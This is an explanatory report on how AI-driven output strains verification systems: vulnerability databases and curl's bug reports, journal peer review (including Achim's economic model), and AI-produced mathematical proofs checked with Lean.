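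By November 2024 NIST had a full team of analysts and was keeping up with new entries, but it admitted its estimate had been "optimistic". Outside organisations were supplying data on the waiting entries in a format NIST could not import efficiently. None of these updates mentions AI.

AI may have had some effect by the April 2026 decision. Submissions in the first quarter were nearly a third higher than a year earlier, and Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, said AI discovery tools had added to the number of product names his team had to handle. But the backlog was already two years old, so NIST would probably have had to cut back eventually even without AI.

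### From invented flaws to real ones

The first AI-generated reports that maintainers received were mostly false. From 2019 curl ran a bug bounty, a scheme that paid researchers over $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws. In 2025 false reports multiplied. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describes one that attributed the flaw to a function that did not exist and included a made-up record of a crash.

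The curl team asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it, according to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software. Banning people also failed, because they could open new accounts. Stenberg ended the bounty in January 2026. Other projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Rails, had seen no similar rise, so curl's experience in 2025 was not typical.

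Then the reports improved. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) dates the change to March:

| Period | Reports to curl | Share confirmed as security flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Less than half the 2025 rate | Above 15% |
| 2025 | 3 to 4 a week | Below 5% |
| Spring 2026 | About double the 2025 rate | 15% to 16% |

In an informal poll on social media, maintainers of more than 20 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they had seen the same trend, though people with the problem were more likely to answer. In late October, curl received about ten reports a day for several days, according to Stenberg's weekly report of 24 October.

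Many accounts date the surge from April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws on its own. Hendrix and Faler (2026), for example, write in *Bugmageddon?* that AI has since found flaws faster than companies and governments can fix them. At curl, however, the change came a month before the announcement, and Mythos found only one minor flaw in its first scan of the program. VulnCheck credits Anthropic with 442 entries up to 9 November, less than half a percent of the year's total, yet Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes "a majority of what we're seeing" to AI. Both can be true if most of the flaws come from other researchers and companies that now search code with AI.

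The monthly figures support the view that AI's effect grew during the year. Google researchers counted 5,045 disclosures in January and 10,740 in August (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation*). The January count was already about a quarter above the 2025 monthly average. Google also found that a handful of companies, including Oracle, accounted for many of the disclosures, so the total depends partly on when large companies search their own products.

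Some entries describe flaws that don't exist. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security company JFrog examined 55 entries from one source and found that AI had invented 54 of them. The invented entries had still reached the official database, and one had the highest possible severity score.

### Why accurate reports take more work

A maintainer can close a report once they have shown it is false, but a confirmed flaw requires further work. For each one, Stenberg writes a patch, works out when the mistake entered the code, drafts a public warning and discusses it all with the researcher. Scientific journals face a similar problem when AI helps people write more papers that deserve a proper review.

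Suppose it takes two hours to dismiss a false report and 20 hours to deal with a real flaw. Four reports a week, of which 5% are real, would take about 12 hours:

4 × (0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 20) = 11.6.

Eight reports a week, of which 15% are real, would take about 38 hours:

8 × (0.85 × 2 + 0.15 × 20) = 37.6.

The number of reports doubles, but the work more than triples. The hours are invented, and the example leaves out ordinary bugs, which pose no security risk but still need fixing. Such bugs made up about 43% of curl's reports earlier in 2026.

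Assessing a report may take longer than fixing the flaw. In his October slides, Stenberg wrote that assessment takes hours to days, while the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed a flaw. Better reports take longer to assess because they are long, detailed and technically correct, and a maintainer must understand them to see whether anyone is at risk. But AI helps by supplying code that reproduces the problem, which used to be hard for researchers to write.

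Some people have told Stenberg to ignore anything written with AI. He replies in *ignore the slop* (2026) that this would leave users exposed to real flaws, and that all of the hundreds of reports curl had received in recent months involved AI. He also explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that the team cannot simply refuse to number minor flaws, because the researcher could appeal and another organisation would issue the number.

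Instead, since 26 October the curl team has handled all but the two most serious grades of flaw in public, so that volunteers can help assess and fix them. Over 90% of recent submissions fell below those two grades. Attackers can now read about these flaws before a fix is ready, but Stenberg accepts this risk because the flaws are minor and the maintainers are close to their limit. The team has also become stricter about what it counts as a security flaw.

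### How well AI sorts and repairs flaws

In November curl tried a free Anthropic service that scans important open-source programs. The service reported 45 security flaws in a single email, and Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Number |
|---|---|
| Security flaw, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

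The scanner found a real problem in 41 of 45 cases but greatly overstated how many threatened security. Only 11% of its reports were real security flaws, which is below curl's usual rate, though with only 45 reports that difference could be chance, and the team had recently raised its standard. Those factors less easily explain the 80% that were ordinary bugs, nearly twice the usual share. An AI that sorted reports with the same judgement would send the maintainers far too many.

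Some of the patches the service proposed were almost exactly right, but people had to write most of the fixes. In the case that was completely wrong, the proposed change would have created the flaw it was supposed to remove. Thirteen days after the email, 11 of the bugs were still unfixed.

Organisations that use the software then have to install the repairs. Hendrix and Faler report that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found. They also cite November outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Federal Aviation Administration as a sign that hurried patches are breaking systems. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra told Poireault in August that he would not yet trust AI to repair critical systems.

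NIST has begun building a system of AI agents to help analyse entries, and planned to present early results in September, according to its *ITL AI Webinar* (2026). AI may do well at routine work such as adding product names. But the system would also need to check that each flaw exists, because adding details to an invented one could make it look more credible.

### How many flaws can wait

NIST's decision to analyse fewer entries is easier to defend if attackers use few of the listed flaws. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Microsoft's October release covered 1,415 flaws, up from about 100 a month before June, and that attackers had used one of the 1,415.

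Estimates of how fast attacks are growing vary. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research unit, found that published flaws rose 105% in a year while additions to CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws rose 37%. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, about two thirds more per month than in 2025. VulnCheck, which uses its own list, finds that attackers consistently exploit about 1.4% of all flaws, which would mean that the number exploited has doubled along with the total.

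CISA's catalogue lists a flaw only after someone has exploited it. Google saw attackers exploiting one flaw within four days of its disclosure. If NIST waits for an attack before it analyses a flaw like this, the details will come too late for the first victims.

Talos expects the surge to level off once AI has checked the world's old code. Stenberg thinks a plateau is possible within a few years, but programmers keep adding new flaws and AI keeps getting better at finding them. Checking new code with AI before release, as curl already does, would help but would not catch flaws that only a later model can find.

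## Peer review of scientific papers

The researchers who review papers for scientific journals are mostly unpaid, and they have more to read. Submissions to the publisher Elsevier rose by about 20% in 2025, and those to Springer Nature by more than 30%. Editors already had trouble finding reviewers, who accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 but only 22% in 2024. Because AI makes papers easier to write, editors may also find it harder to tell which ones deserve a careful reading.

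An editor first decides whether to reject a paper immediately (a desk rejection) or send it to specialists in the same field. These reviewers look for mistakes and judge whether the findings are new and important, but they rarely repeat the experiments. The editor then decides whether to publish the paper. An author whose paper is rejected can send it to another journal.

### How many papers arrive

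| | Submissions in 2024 | Submissions in 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsevier | 3.5 million | Over 4.2 million | About 20% |
| Springer Nature | 2.3 million | 3.1 million | More than 30% |
| arXiv | 248,823 | 284,486 | 14.3% |

*The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) takes Elsevier's totals from the annual reports of its parent company, RELX. RELX executives told investors that submissions had grown by over 20% and published articles by 10%, according to MarketBeat's *Relx Q4 Earnings Call Highlights*. Springer Nature announced its 2025 total in *Springer Nature’s 2025 Annual Report shows increased impact and value* (2026), and the 2024 figure comes from Knowledgespeak's *Springer Nature reports growth in open access and AI-powered publishing enhancements*. The counts in the third row come from the *Monthly Submissions* page of arXiv, a free server where researchers post papers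 before peer review. For comparison, the number of published papers grew by roughly 4% to 6% a year over much of the twentieth century.

Submissions can grow faster than research does, because a rejected paper counts as a new submission when its authors send it to another journal. Springer Nature published 482,000 research articles in 2024, about 21% of the submissions it received, and 539,000 in 2025, about 17%. If every submission in a given year had the same chance of publication and authors resubmitted each paper until a journal accepted it, the average paper would have needed 4.8 submissions in 2024 and 5.8 in 2025, so the same papers would produce about 20% more submissions. Many authors give up, so the real effect is probably smaller.

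Journals that use ScholarOne, a system for handling submissions, received 33% more papers in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, after growth of 17% the year before. In *Is Growth Always Good News*, Dahl (2026) reports that submissions rose 81% at journals that had fewer than 15 a quarter in 2025, and 20% at those that had more than 1,500. Dahl, who manages ScholarOne, thinks this could reflect either real growth in research or hasty AI-assisted papers aimed at the journals least able to screen them, and says the data cannot show which. Some of the gap is probably statistical, since a journal can fall into the smallest group because of an unusually quiet quarter and would then tend to grow the next year regardless of AI.

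Editors have shielded reviewers from part of the increase in submissions by rejecting more papers at the desk, without sending them out for review. Between 2022 and 2025, desk rejections on ScholarOne rose by 72%, while decisions of all kinds rose by 43%. Editors made 1.69 desk rejections for each paper they accepted in 2022 and 2.49 in 2025. But an editor who decides quickly has to rely more on how a paper looks.

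### Why reviewers turn down more requests

NISO's *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review* (2026) summarises a report by Silverchair, the owner of ScholarOne, which found a fall in accepted invitations to review in eight years of ScholarOne data. American Nurse reports that an editor now sends an average of 4.5 invitations to secure one reviewer, up from 2.3 in 2018.

The acceptance rate fell by about half, but the number of invitations more than doubled over roughly the same period. Twice as many invitations at half the acceptance rate produce about the same number of reviews (2 × 0.22 = 0.44, compared with 0.43). The pool of reviewers also grew by 54%, so if invitations had exactly doubled, the average person in the pool would have agreed to about a third fewer reviews.

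AI cannot explain most of the difficulty in finding reviewers. At six ecology and evolution journals, the share of invitations that led to a completed review had already fallen from about 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015, according to a study by Fox and colleagues that Achim cites. Editors may also be asking the wrong people. Silverchair found that the methods editors use most to find reviewers work worst, and that an existing relationship works best. Of every 100 people invited, 78 decline or never reply, and editors wait a combined 407 days for them, or about five days each. An editor who invited one person at a time would therefore lose about 18 days before finding a reviewer.

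### When polished writing stopped being a good sign

Kusumegi and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, studied more than two million preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, reports that authors who adopted language models increased their output by 23.7% to 89.3%, depending on their field and background. These authors chose when to start using AI, and some may have started because they already had more results to write up, which would make AI's effect look larger than it was.

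The researchers also found that more sophisticated writing was associated with a higher chance of later publication among papers written without AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. An editor who cannot tell which papers are AI-assisted therefore cannot know whether sophisticated writing is a good or bad sign. Galdin and Silbert found a similar problem with freelancers' job applications.

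Good prose, additional statistical tests and analyses of more data sets all took effort and helped set strong papers apart. AI makes all of them easier to produce, and reviewers need time to check the extra tests and analyses.

### Achim's model

Peter Achim, an economist at the University of York, built a mathematical model of what happens to peer review when such work becomes cheap. It has six main quantities:

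- The **researcher type**, θ, is what the author privately knows about the quality of the project.
- **Scope**, x, is how ambitious the paper is in ways the editor can see, such as the number of data sets.
- **Review depth**, r, is how intensively reviewers examine the paper.
- **Verified value**, v(x, r, θ), is the scientific value that the review can be expected to establish.
- **Review load**, ℓ(x, r, θ), is the reviewer time this takes.
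- **Reviewer capacity**, T, is the total time that reviewers volunteer.

An unreviewed paper has no verified value, however good it is. Authors want their paper's verified value to exceed c(x, θ), the cost of producing it. The editor announces how deeply reviewers will examine papers of each scope and tries to get the most verified value from the available hours.

An hour of review establishes more when the paper is strong, so the editor would like to give strong papers most of the hours. But the editor sees only the scope, and a weak author can write an ambitious-looking paper to get the deeper review. With H for strong and L for weak, weak authors will not imitate strong ones as long as

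v(x_H, r_H, θ_L) − v(x_L, r_L, θ_L) ≤ c(x_H, θ_L) − c(x_L, θ_L).

A weak author benefits from imitating an ambitious paper when the gain from the review such papers receive outweighs the extra work of writing one. When ambitious papers took much more work, that kept weak authors away. As AI reduces the work, the editor has to make imitation less rewarding, by giving strong papers less review or weak papers more. Either change shifts reviewers' time to papers where it establishes less.

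The editor could instead demand more ambitious papers, but reviewers would have to check the extra material. Achim proves that keeping a fixed gap on the left side would eventually take more reviewer time than any finite budget allows. Past some level of technology, total verified value stops rising and may fall, even if the editor always makes the best choice. Reviewers in the model volunteer because their work contributes to science, so they then offer fewer hours, which increases the loss.

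### An illustration with two types of author

This example uses invented numbers and is much simpler than Achim's model. Ten strong and ten weak authors each submit one paper, and reviewers have 100 hours. Each hour of review verifies 3 points of value on a strong paper and 1 point on a weak one, and the author receives the same number of points. A basic paper takes no effort to write, while an ambitious one takes K points of effort.

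If each strong paper gets h_H hours and each weak paper h_L, the 100 hours allow h_H + h_L = 10. Weak authors will write basic papers only if h_H − h_L is no more than K. For K up to 10, the editor does best by making the gap exactly K, which gives

total verified value = 10(3h_H + h_L) = 200 + 10K.

The last two columns of the table show the results if reviewers adjust the time they offer in proportion to the value an average hour establishes, starting from 100 hours when that value is 3 points.

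| Cost of an ambitious paper (K) | Hours per strong paper | Hours per weak paper | Verified value from 100 hours | Hours reviewers end up offering | Verified value from those hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 300 | 100 | 300 |
| 6 | 8 | 2 | 260 | 89 | 238 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 220 | 75 | 171 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 200 | 67 | 133 |

The number of papers and their quality are the same in every row. The loss comes entirely from the hours the editor has to move from strong papers to weak ones, and from the reviewers who then withdraw. Strong authors still write ambitious papers in the third row because each extra hour of review is worth three points to them.

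If an ambitious paper takes 2 units of effort to produce, the editor could require such papers to be three times as large, which would bring the effort back to 6. But if the added material contributed nothing and reviewers needed three hours per paper to check it, the original 100 hours of review would establish only 200 points. The editor would do better to accept 220 points without the requirement.

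Making papers easier to produce can also help at first. If an ambitious paper took 40 points of effort, even strong authors would not write one, since they would earn only 30 with ten hours of review. Reducing the effort to 20 would make ambitious work worthwhile for them without tempting weak authors to copy it.

Society may be no worse off when verified value falls. Strong authors spend 100 points of effort on ambitious papers in the first row and none in the last. With reviewers' hours fixed at 100, that saving exactly offsets the fall in verified value from 300 points to 200. Achim likewise finds that overall welfare could rise or fall.

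### What would reverse the loss

If editors could see the quality of each project, weak authors would gain nothing by imitating strong ones. In the example, the editor would give all 100 hours to strong papers and get 300 points in every row. Achim proves more generally that when quality is observable, making papers easier to produce never reduces verified knowledge or reviewers' time, and may increase both. The model leaves out what editors know about quality from an author's earlier work, but relying on that would favour established researchers over newcomers.

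Better checking technology lets reviewers do more in each hour. If they could do twice as much, the same 100 hours would establish 420 points at a cost of 2, well above the original 300. Editors would still waste some of the improvement, since they could get 600 points if they knew which papers were strong. Achim suggests having computers check calculations and code, as they already check formal proofs, so that reviewers can concentrate on whether a result is new and important.

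A submission fee can replace the deterrent that AI has removed, provided that the fee rises with a paper's scope. In the third row, any fee from 8 to 28 points on ambitious papers would restore the 300 points, because paying it would benefit strong authors but not weak ones. A flat fee would not separate the two groups if all of them still submitted, since they would pay the same whichever kind of paper they wrote. Yet journal fees are mostly flat. Johan Fourie's census of 500 economics journals, which Achim cites, found that 22.6% charge for submissions, with a median fee of $143. Fees also screen partly by wealth, because $143 may be trivial to a well-funded laboratory but too much for a researcher without a grant.

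These results depend on assumptions that may not hold. In the model, AI makes papers less work to produce but does not improve the research or speed up reviewing. The model also assumes that authors lose nothing if a deep review finds no merit in their paper, whereas real authors with weak papers may prefer a careless reviewer. Achim does not estimate how close journals are to the point where verified knowledge starts to fall, or how far it would fall. In some versions of the model, the decline stops once editors treat all papers alike, and in others it continues indefinitely. The findings of Kusumegi and colleagues support the first step of the argument, that a sign of quality that once took effort to produce has lost its meaning, but they do not show that journals now verify less.

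The model also holds the number of researchers fixed, so it leaves out the growth in submissions. Achim points to other work on that problem, including a model by Bergstrom and Gross in which overloaded reviewers make more mistakes and authors respond by submitting more papers, hoping for a lucky decision.

### Reviews written by AI

Reviewers are already using AI to save time. In Silverchair's survey, 53% said they used it for peer review tasks, mostly without guidance from the publisher. Naito reports that an estimated 21% of reviews at ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference, were fully AI-generated. The estimate comes from Pangram, whose detector Shah and Levy used on lawsuits. If each paper had four reviews and the AI-generated ones were spread randomly across papers, about 61% of papers would have received at least one (1 − 0.79⁴). Detection doesn't show whether a reviewer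 read the paper and used AI only to write up the comments, or never opened the paper.

Trials so far provide more evidence about whether AI feedback is useful than about whether it is correct. *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?* (Liang et al., 2024) compared GPT-4's comments with those of human reviewers. For papers in Nature journals, about 31% of GPT-4's points overlapped with a human reviewer's, while two human reviewers overlapped by about 29%. The humans agreed little even with each other. As in Utah's prescription pilot, agreement is also weak evidence of quality, because two reviewers can raise different points that are all correct.

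In a large randomised trial at ICLR 2025, an AI system gave reviewers feedback on more than 20,000 reviews, pointing out vague criticisms and possible misunderstandings (Thakkar et al., 2025, *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*). Of the reviewers who received feedback, 27% revised their reviews. The revised reviews were longer, and researchers who did not know which version was which generally found them more informative. However, a clearer review can still be wrong, and the trial did not establish whether the conference accepted better papers.

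Both trials used models that are now old, and current ones may find more errors. An editor could test this by inserting known mistakes into papers and comparing how many AI and human reviewers each catch. The editor would also need to count false alarms, since authors have to spend time answering each one.

Reviewers already miss some mistakes that a simple search would find. According to Naito, about one in 20 papers accepted in 2025 by USENIX Security and two machine learning conferences, one of them NeurIPS, contained at least two references that AI had probably invented. The Next Web describes a study of biomedical papers in which the share with a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026. Software can look up every reference in a database, and editors could then check those it fails to find. Someone would still have to read the real references to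 see whether they support the paper's claims.

### New limits at arXiv

Volunteer moderators at arXiv check whether a submission is suitable but do not review it fully. Since 2025 they have faced so many AI-assisted papers that the server has introduced several restrictions:

- The computer science section accepts review articles and position papers only after they have passed peer review elsewhere. Many of the review articles it had been receiving were little more than an "annotated bibliography", according to The Decoder.
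- Since 21 January 2026, first-time submitters have needed an endorsement from an established author in their field. Previously an email address from a reputable institution was enough, Library Learning Space (2026) reports.
- Each person may submit at most two new papers a month.
- Authors who submit unchecked AI output risk a year's suspension, according to CERN Courier (2026).

The endorsement rule gives moderators some of the information that Achim's editor lacks, but it disadvantages researchers who know nobody in the field. The monthly limit encourages prolific authors to choose their best work but still allows them 24 papers a year.

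Naito argues that institutions gain more by slowing the growth of submissions than by hiring reviewers. If the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays overload by only about 2.6 years (ln 2 ÷ ln 1.3). A limit on total submissions would stop that growth, but arXiv's limit applies to each person, so the total can still rise as more people submit. In Naito's simulations, capping the total workload delayed overload by a median of three years compared with adding capacity alone. That figure depends on assumed growth rates and has not been tested at a journal.

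The threat of suspension makes carelessness riskier. Moderators need "incontrovertible evidence", such as an invented reference or an instruction that the AI left in the text. A section chair must confirm the penalty, and the author can appeal. Research integrity experts welcomed the rule but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Anyone who uses AI to produce weak papers in bulk can also avoid suspension by checking the references and deleting the AI's leftover instructions.

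## Mathematicians and AI proofs

Achim's suggestion that computers check the routine parts of a paper has gone furthest in mathematics. In autumn 2026 AI systems proved several of the field's most famous conjectures, and programs checked the proofs within days. Mathematicians don't need a licence, so their authority rests on being able to tell a correct proof from a wrong one and knowing which results matter and why. Software can now do much of the checking, while AI companies own the strongest models and choose many of the problems.

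### Waves, needles and primes

On 18 October OpenAI's model produced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. Waves can focus at a point, as light does behind a lens. Sogge conjectured that the most extreme focusing is always brief, so at a typical moment the wave is much more spread out. Three mathematicians proved the two-dimensional case in 2019, according to *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, a summary on a Chinese news site (杨, 2026). OpenAI's proof covers every dimension.

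It also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which says that a region containing a needle pointing in every direction must have the full dimension of the space around it, even if the region has zero volume. Human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only in 2025. OpenAI had a computer-checkable version of the whole argument on 19 October and published it a week later.

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about prime numbers. Primes thin out as numbers grow, and a standard formula estimates how many there are up to any number x. Up to a trillion, it gives 37,607,950,281, which is 38,263 too many. If the hypothesis is true, then for every x from 2,657 upwards the error is less than

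√x · ln x / (8π).

For a trillion, this limit is about 1.1 million, or 0.003% of the primes up to that number. Computers had checked many individual cases, but only a proof could cover all of them. Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, which encodes the primes. Under the hypothesis, every input where the function equals zero has real part exactly 1/2, apart from some well-understood exceptions.

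Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. He said he guided the search from a simpler setting and Claude made a crucial suggestion late on, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). He released 17 million lines of code but no paper. The code also proves the generalised hypothesis for the family of Dirichlet L-functions, but some broader versions remain open.

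### What a computer check guarantees

Both proofs are formal proofs, written so that a computer program can check every step. Their authors used Lean, a programming language that Leonardo de Moura created in 2013. In his slides, de Moura gives the example that the square of an odd number is odd. A number n is odd if n = 2k + 1 for some whole number k. Then

n² = 4k² + 4k + 1 = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1,

which again has the form of an odd number. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the definitions and the rules of logic. It applies the same test whoever wrote the proof, so nobody has to trust the AI.

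Lean's kernel cannot check whether a formal statement matches the theorem people intended. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. If someone forgot to write "positive", 0³ + 1³ = 1³ would be a counterexample, and Lean would rightly accept a one-line disproof of the misstated theorem.

The checker can also have faults. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, since fixed, that let Lean accept a very short, false proof.

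On 12 November Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, published four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four within a day of Alpöge's announcement:

| Question | How they checked |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement right? | Alpöge used the version already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, which specialists had examined |
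| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people built it and got the same file |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two programs compared his theorem with Mathlib's |
| Is the proof valid? | They ran several checkers, including some by outsiders in other programming languages |

The first answer matters most because Alpöge could not have adjusted the statement to suit his proof, as KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out. Using different checkers guards against bugs like the one Trail of Bits found. One checker, con-leche, is partly Claude's own work, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026). That would be worrying if con-leche were the only checker, but Lean's official kernel also accepted the proof. The Riemann hypothesis is therefore a theorem, although nobody yet understands why it is true.

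### Hundreds of results at once

Checking was less complete for an earlier release. On 6 October OpenAI published 719 manuscripts on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), an analysis from four days later, reports that OpenAI considered 63% of the problems fully solved and had solved special cases of another 27%. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which the analysis calls normal for frontier mathematics.

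OpenAI had put the main results of 300 manuscripts into Lean, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Verge. Nobody had yet confirmed that those formal statements matched the original problems. For the other 419 manuscripts, people had to check the arguments as well. At 40 hours per manuscript, this would take one expert about 16,800 hours, or nine years of full-time work. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing.

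Checking a proof takes little effort only once someone has written it formally, but writing formal proofs is getting easier too. Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, published in 1995, took months to verify. In 2026 Claude wrote a formal proof of the theorem in 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. Someone who knows the subject still has to check that the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant, but this usually takes far less time than checking a proof.

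### How mathematicians responded

Mathematicians quickly accepted the machine checks but objected, mainly to how OpenAI chose, released and credited its results. In August, after the company published ten results, Howlett reported complaints about its approach in *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. A month later, 24 winners of the Fields Medal, often described as the Nobel Prize of mathematics, signed a letter of objection, according to Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods* (2026).

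Nine researchers then issued guidelines for AI companies through an advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Сизов (2026), in *Математичні рішення OpenAI не відповідають галузевим стандартам*, a Ukrainian summary of a TechCrunch report, compares the guidelines with what OpenAI did in October. The group's first request was for companies to stop testing their in-house models on hard mathematical problems, but OpenAI continued to do so. The group also wanted formal proofs of results that people do not understand, and information on how the models reached them. OpenAI published its results quickly, as the group had asked, but included an account of the model's reasoning with only ten manuscripts. The group left mathematicians to judge how well OpenAI had followed the guidelines.

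OpenAI changed its approach for the local smoothing proof. In OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, published on 26 October, the company describes its manuscripts as "raw research data" and says it asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" who organise groups to make sense of them. The experts recommended a different plan for each of three results:

- For local smoothing, OpenAI published the AI's written proof and the Lean version immediately.
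- The second result disproves the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held belief about how slowly computers must solve certain logic problems. Two of the people who proposed it are helping to lead the effort to verify and explain the disproof.
- The third is a proof that part of the physics of subatomic particles has a rigorous mathematical basis. OpenAI had put only the first two into Lean, so experts, including a Nobel laureate, are reviewing this one.

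The second plan illustrates how experts' authority has changed. Those who proposed the hypothesis could not overrule a valid formal proof, but OpenAI still needed them to explain what followed from it. In the third case, the reviewers' judgement still decides whether people believe the result.

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) argued in November that OpenAI's lack of transparency was still causing problems two months after its first advances. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, had complained that the company's description of its method "would never pass peer review". A Lean proof shows that a theorem is true however poorly the method is described, but readers still need a good description to judge how capable the model is, because otherwise they cannot tell how much people helped it or how often it failed. Leech and colleagues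 provide some of this information, reporting that OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems to get its 372 results.

Journals and prize committees face a different problem, because their rules assume there is a paper to read. When Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture about stacking spheres in 1998, his proof relied on long computer calculations. Referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* spent years on it and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct. The journal published it in 2005, and Hales's team finished a formal proof in 2014. Lean has now verified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in a day, giving the certainty that Hales's referees lacked, but there is no article for referees to assess. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof but requires formal publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance, so Alpöge would first have to write something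 that a journal could publish.

The preprint server arXiv is not designed for such volumes either. It limits each author to two new papers a month, so a single author would need 30 years to post OpenAI's 719 manuscripts. OpenAI put them on the code-sharing site GitHub instead.

### Who gets the credit and who picks the problems

Lean checks a proof's logic but not its citations. The worst dispute over credit concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on them, using [an approach](#) that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa began.

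Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that both their project and OpenAI's relied on Lean. OpenAI started on 1 September, after its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Clay Institute's prize problems, and announced a solution a week later. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that Buckmaster publicly questioned whether the company had rushed to pursue an approach it learned about from his work.

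A smaller complaint may be more typical. *On OpenAI's sloppiness in citations*, posted on a Yeshiva University website, identifies passages resembling a ten-year-old paper that OpenAI had not cited. The search stopped after barely two pages. The similarity does not prove that the model copied the paper, but a human author would have had to search the literature, and here a reader had to find the omission.

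The Navier–Stokes effort used about 10,000 AI agents and cost millions of dollars, which no ordinary mathematics department could afford. By October the cost per result was far lower, but the model was still unreleased, so outsiders could not use it. In November, OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists* announced that free access would expand to up to 200,000 researchers. New grants are for ChatGPT Plus, a consumer subscription, so they do not give researchers the same access as the company's own staff.

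Part of the companies' advantage comes from trying many problems. After OpenAI announced its ten August results, people got two publicly available models to prove one of them in an ordinary chat, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Knowing that the problem was solvable was a large hint, but their success suggests that researchers could prove more with public models if they knew which problems to try. Whoever picks the problems also has considerable influence over the field. A company that wants attention will tend to pick famous problems, which may not be the ones whose solutions would teach mathematicians most.

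### Proofs that nobody can read

Alpöge tried to produce a readable version of his proof, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* (Romero, 2026) reports that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Reading it at 50 pages a day would take almost 14 years. A much shorter explanation may exist, but someone still has to find it.

Even a proof of normal length can be hard to learn from. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen describes a manuscript in his own field that explains routine preparation at length, then introduces the main new idea in its fourth section without comment. He writes that there was a Lean proof, but "that doesn't give me any understanding". He wished OpenAI had used a few more prompts to improve the writing.

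Companies and mathematicians have handled this better before. When an OpenAI model disproved a geometry conjecture in May, outside mathematicians checked the argument and wrote a companion paper explaining it, according to OpenAI's *Model disproves discrete geometry conjecture*. It is practical to do this for one result, but much harder for 372.

### Careers for young mathematicians

A doctoral student may spend four years on one open problem. OpenAI's model got a full or partial result on about 9% of the problems it tried in October. If a company tried the student's problem once a year, with an independent 9% chance each time, the chance that it would be at least partly solved before the thesis was finished would be about 31% (1 − 0.91⁴). The true risk could be higher, because models are improving and students usually work on easier problems than the famous ones OpenAI chose. It could also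 be lower, because companies may never try an obscure problem.

AI can also overtake the work of established researchers. Buzzard holds a five-year grant to write a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Claude finished in 11 days. He compiled the code himself and said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Buzzard already has a professorship and a reputation, but a student in his position might have nothing to show a hiring committee. Students, like trainees in law or medicine, also learn by struggling with problems that AI can now solve for them.

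AI is not ahead everywhere. On 19 November Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* column reported that a race to find "high-ranking curves", whose equations have unusually rich sets of solutions, showed AI's current limits. But a student who assumes those limits will last when choosing a thesis topic is taking a risk.

### Whether mathematics gains or loses

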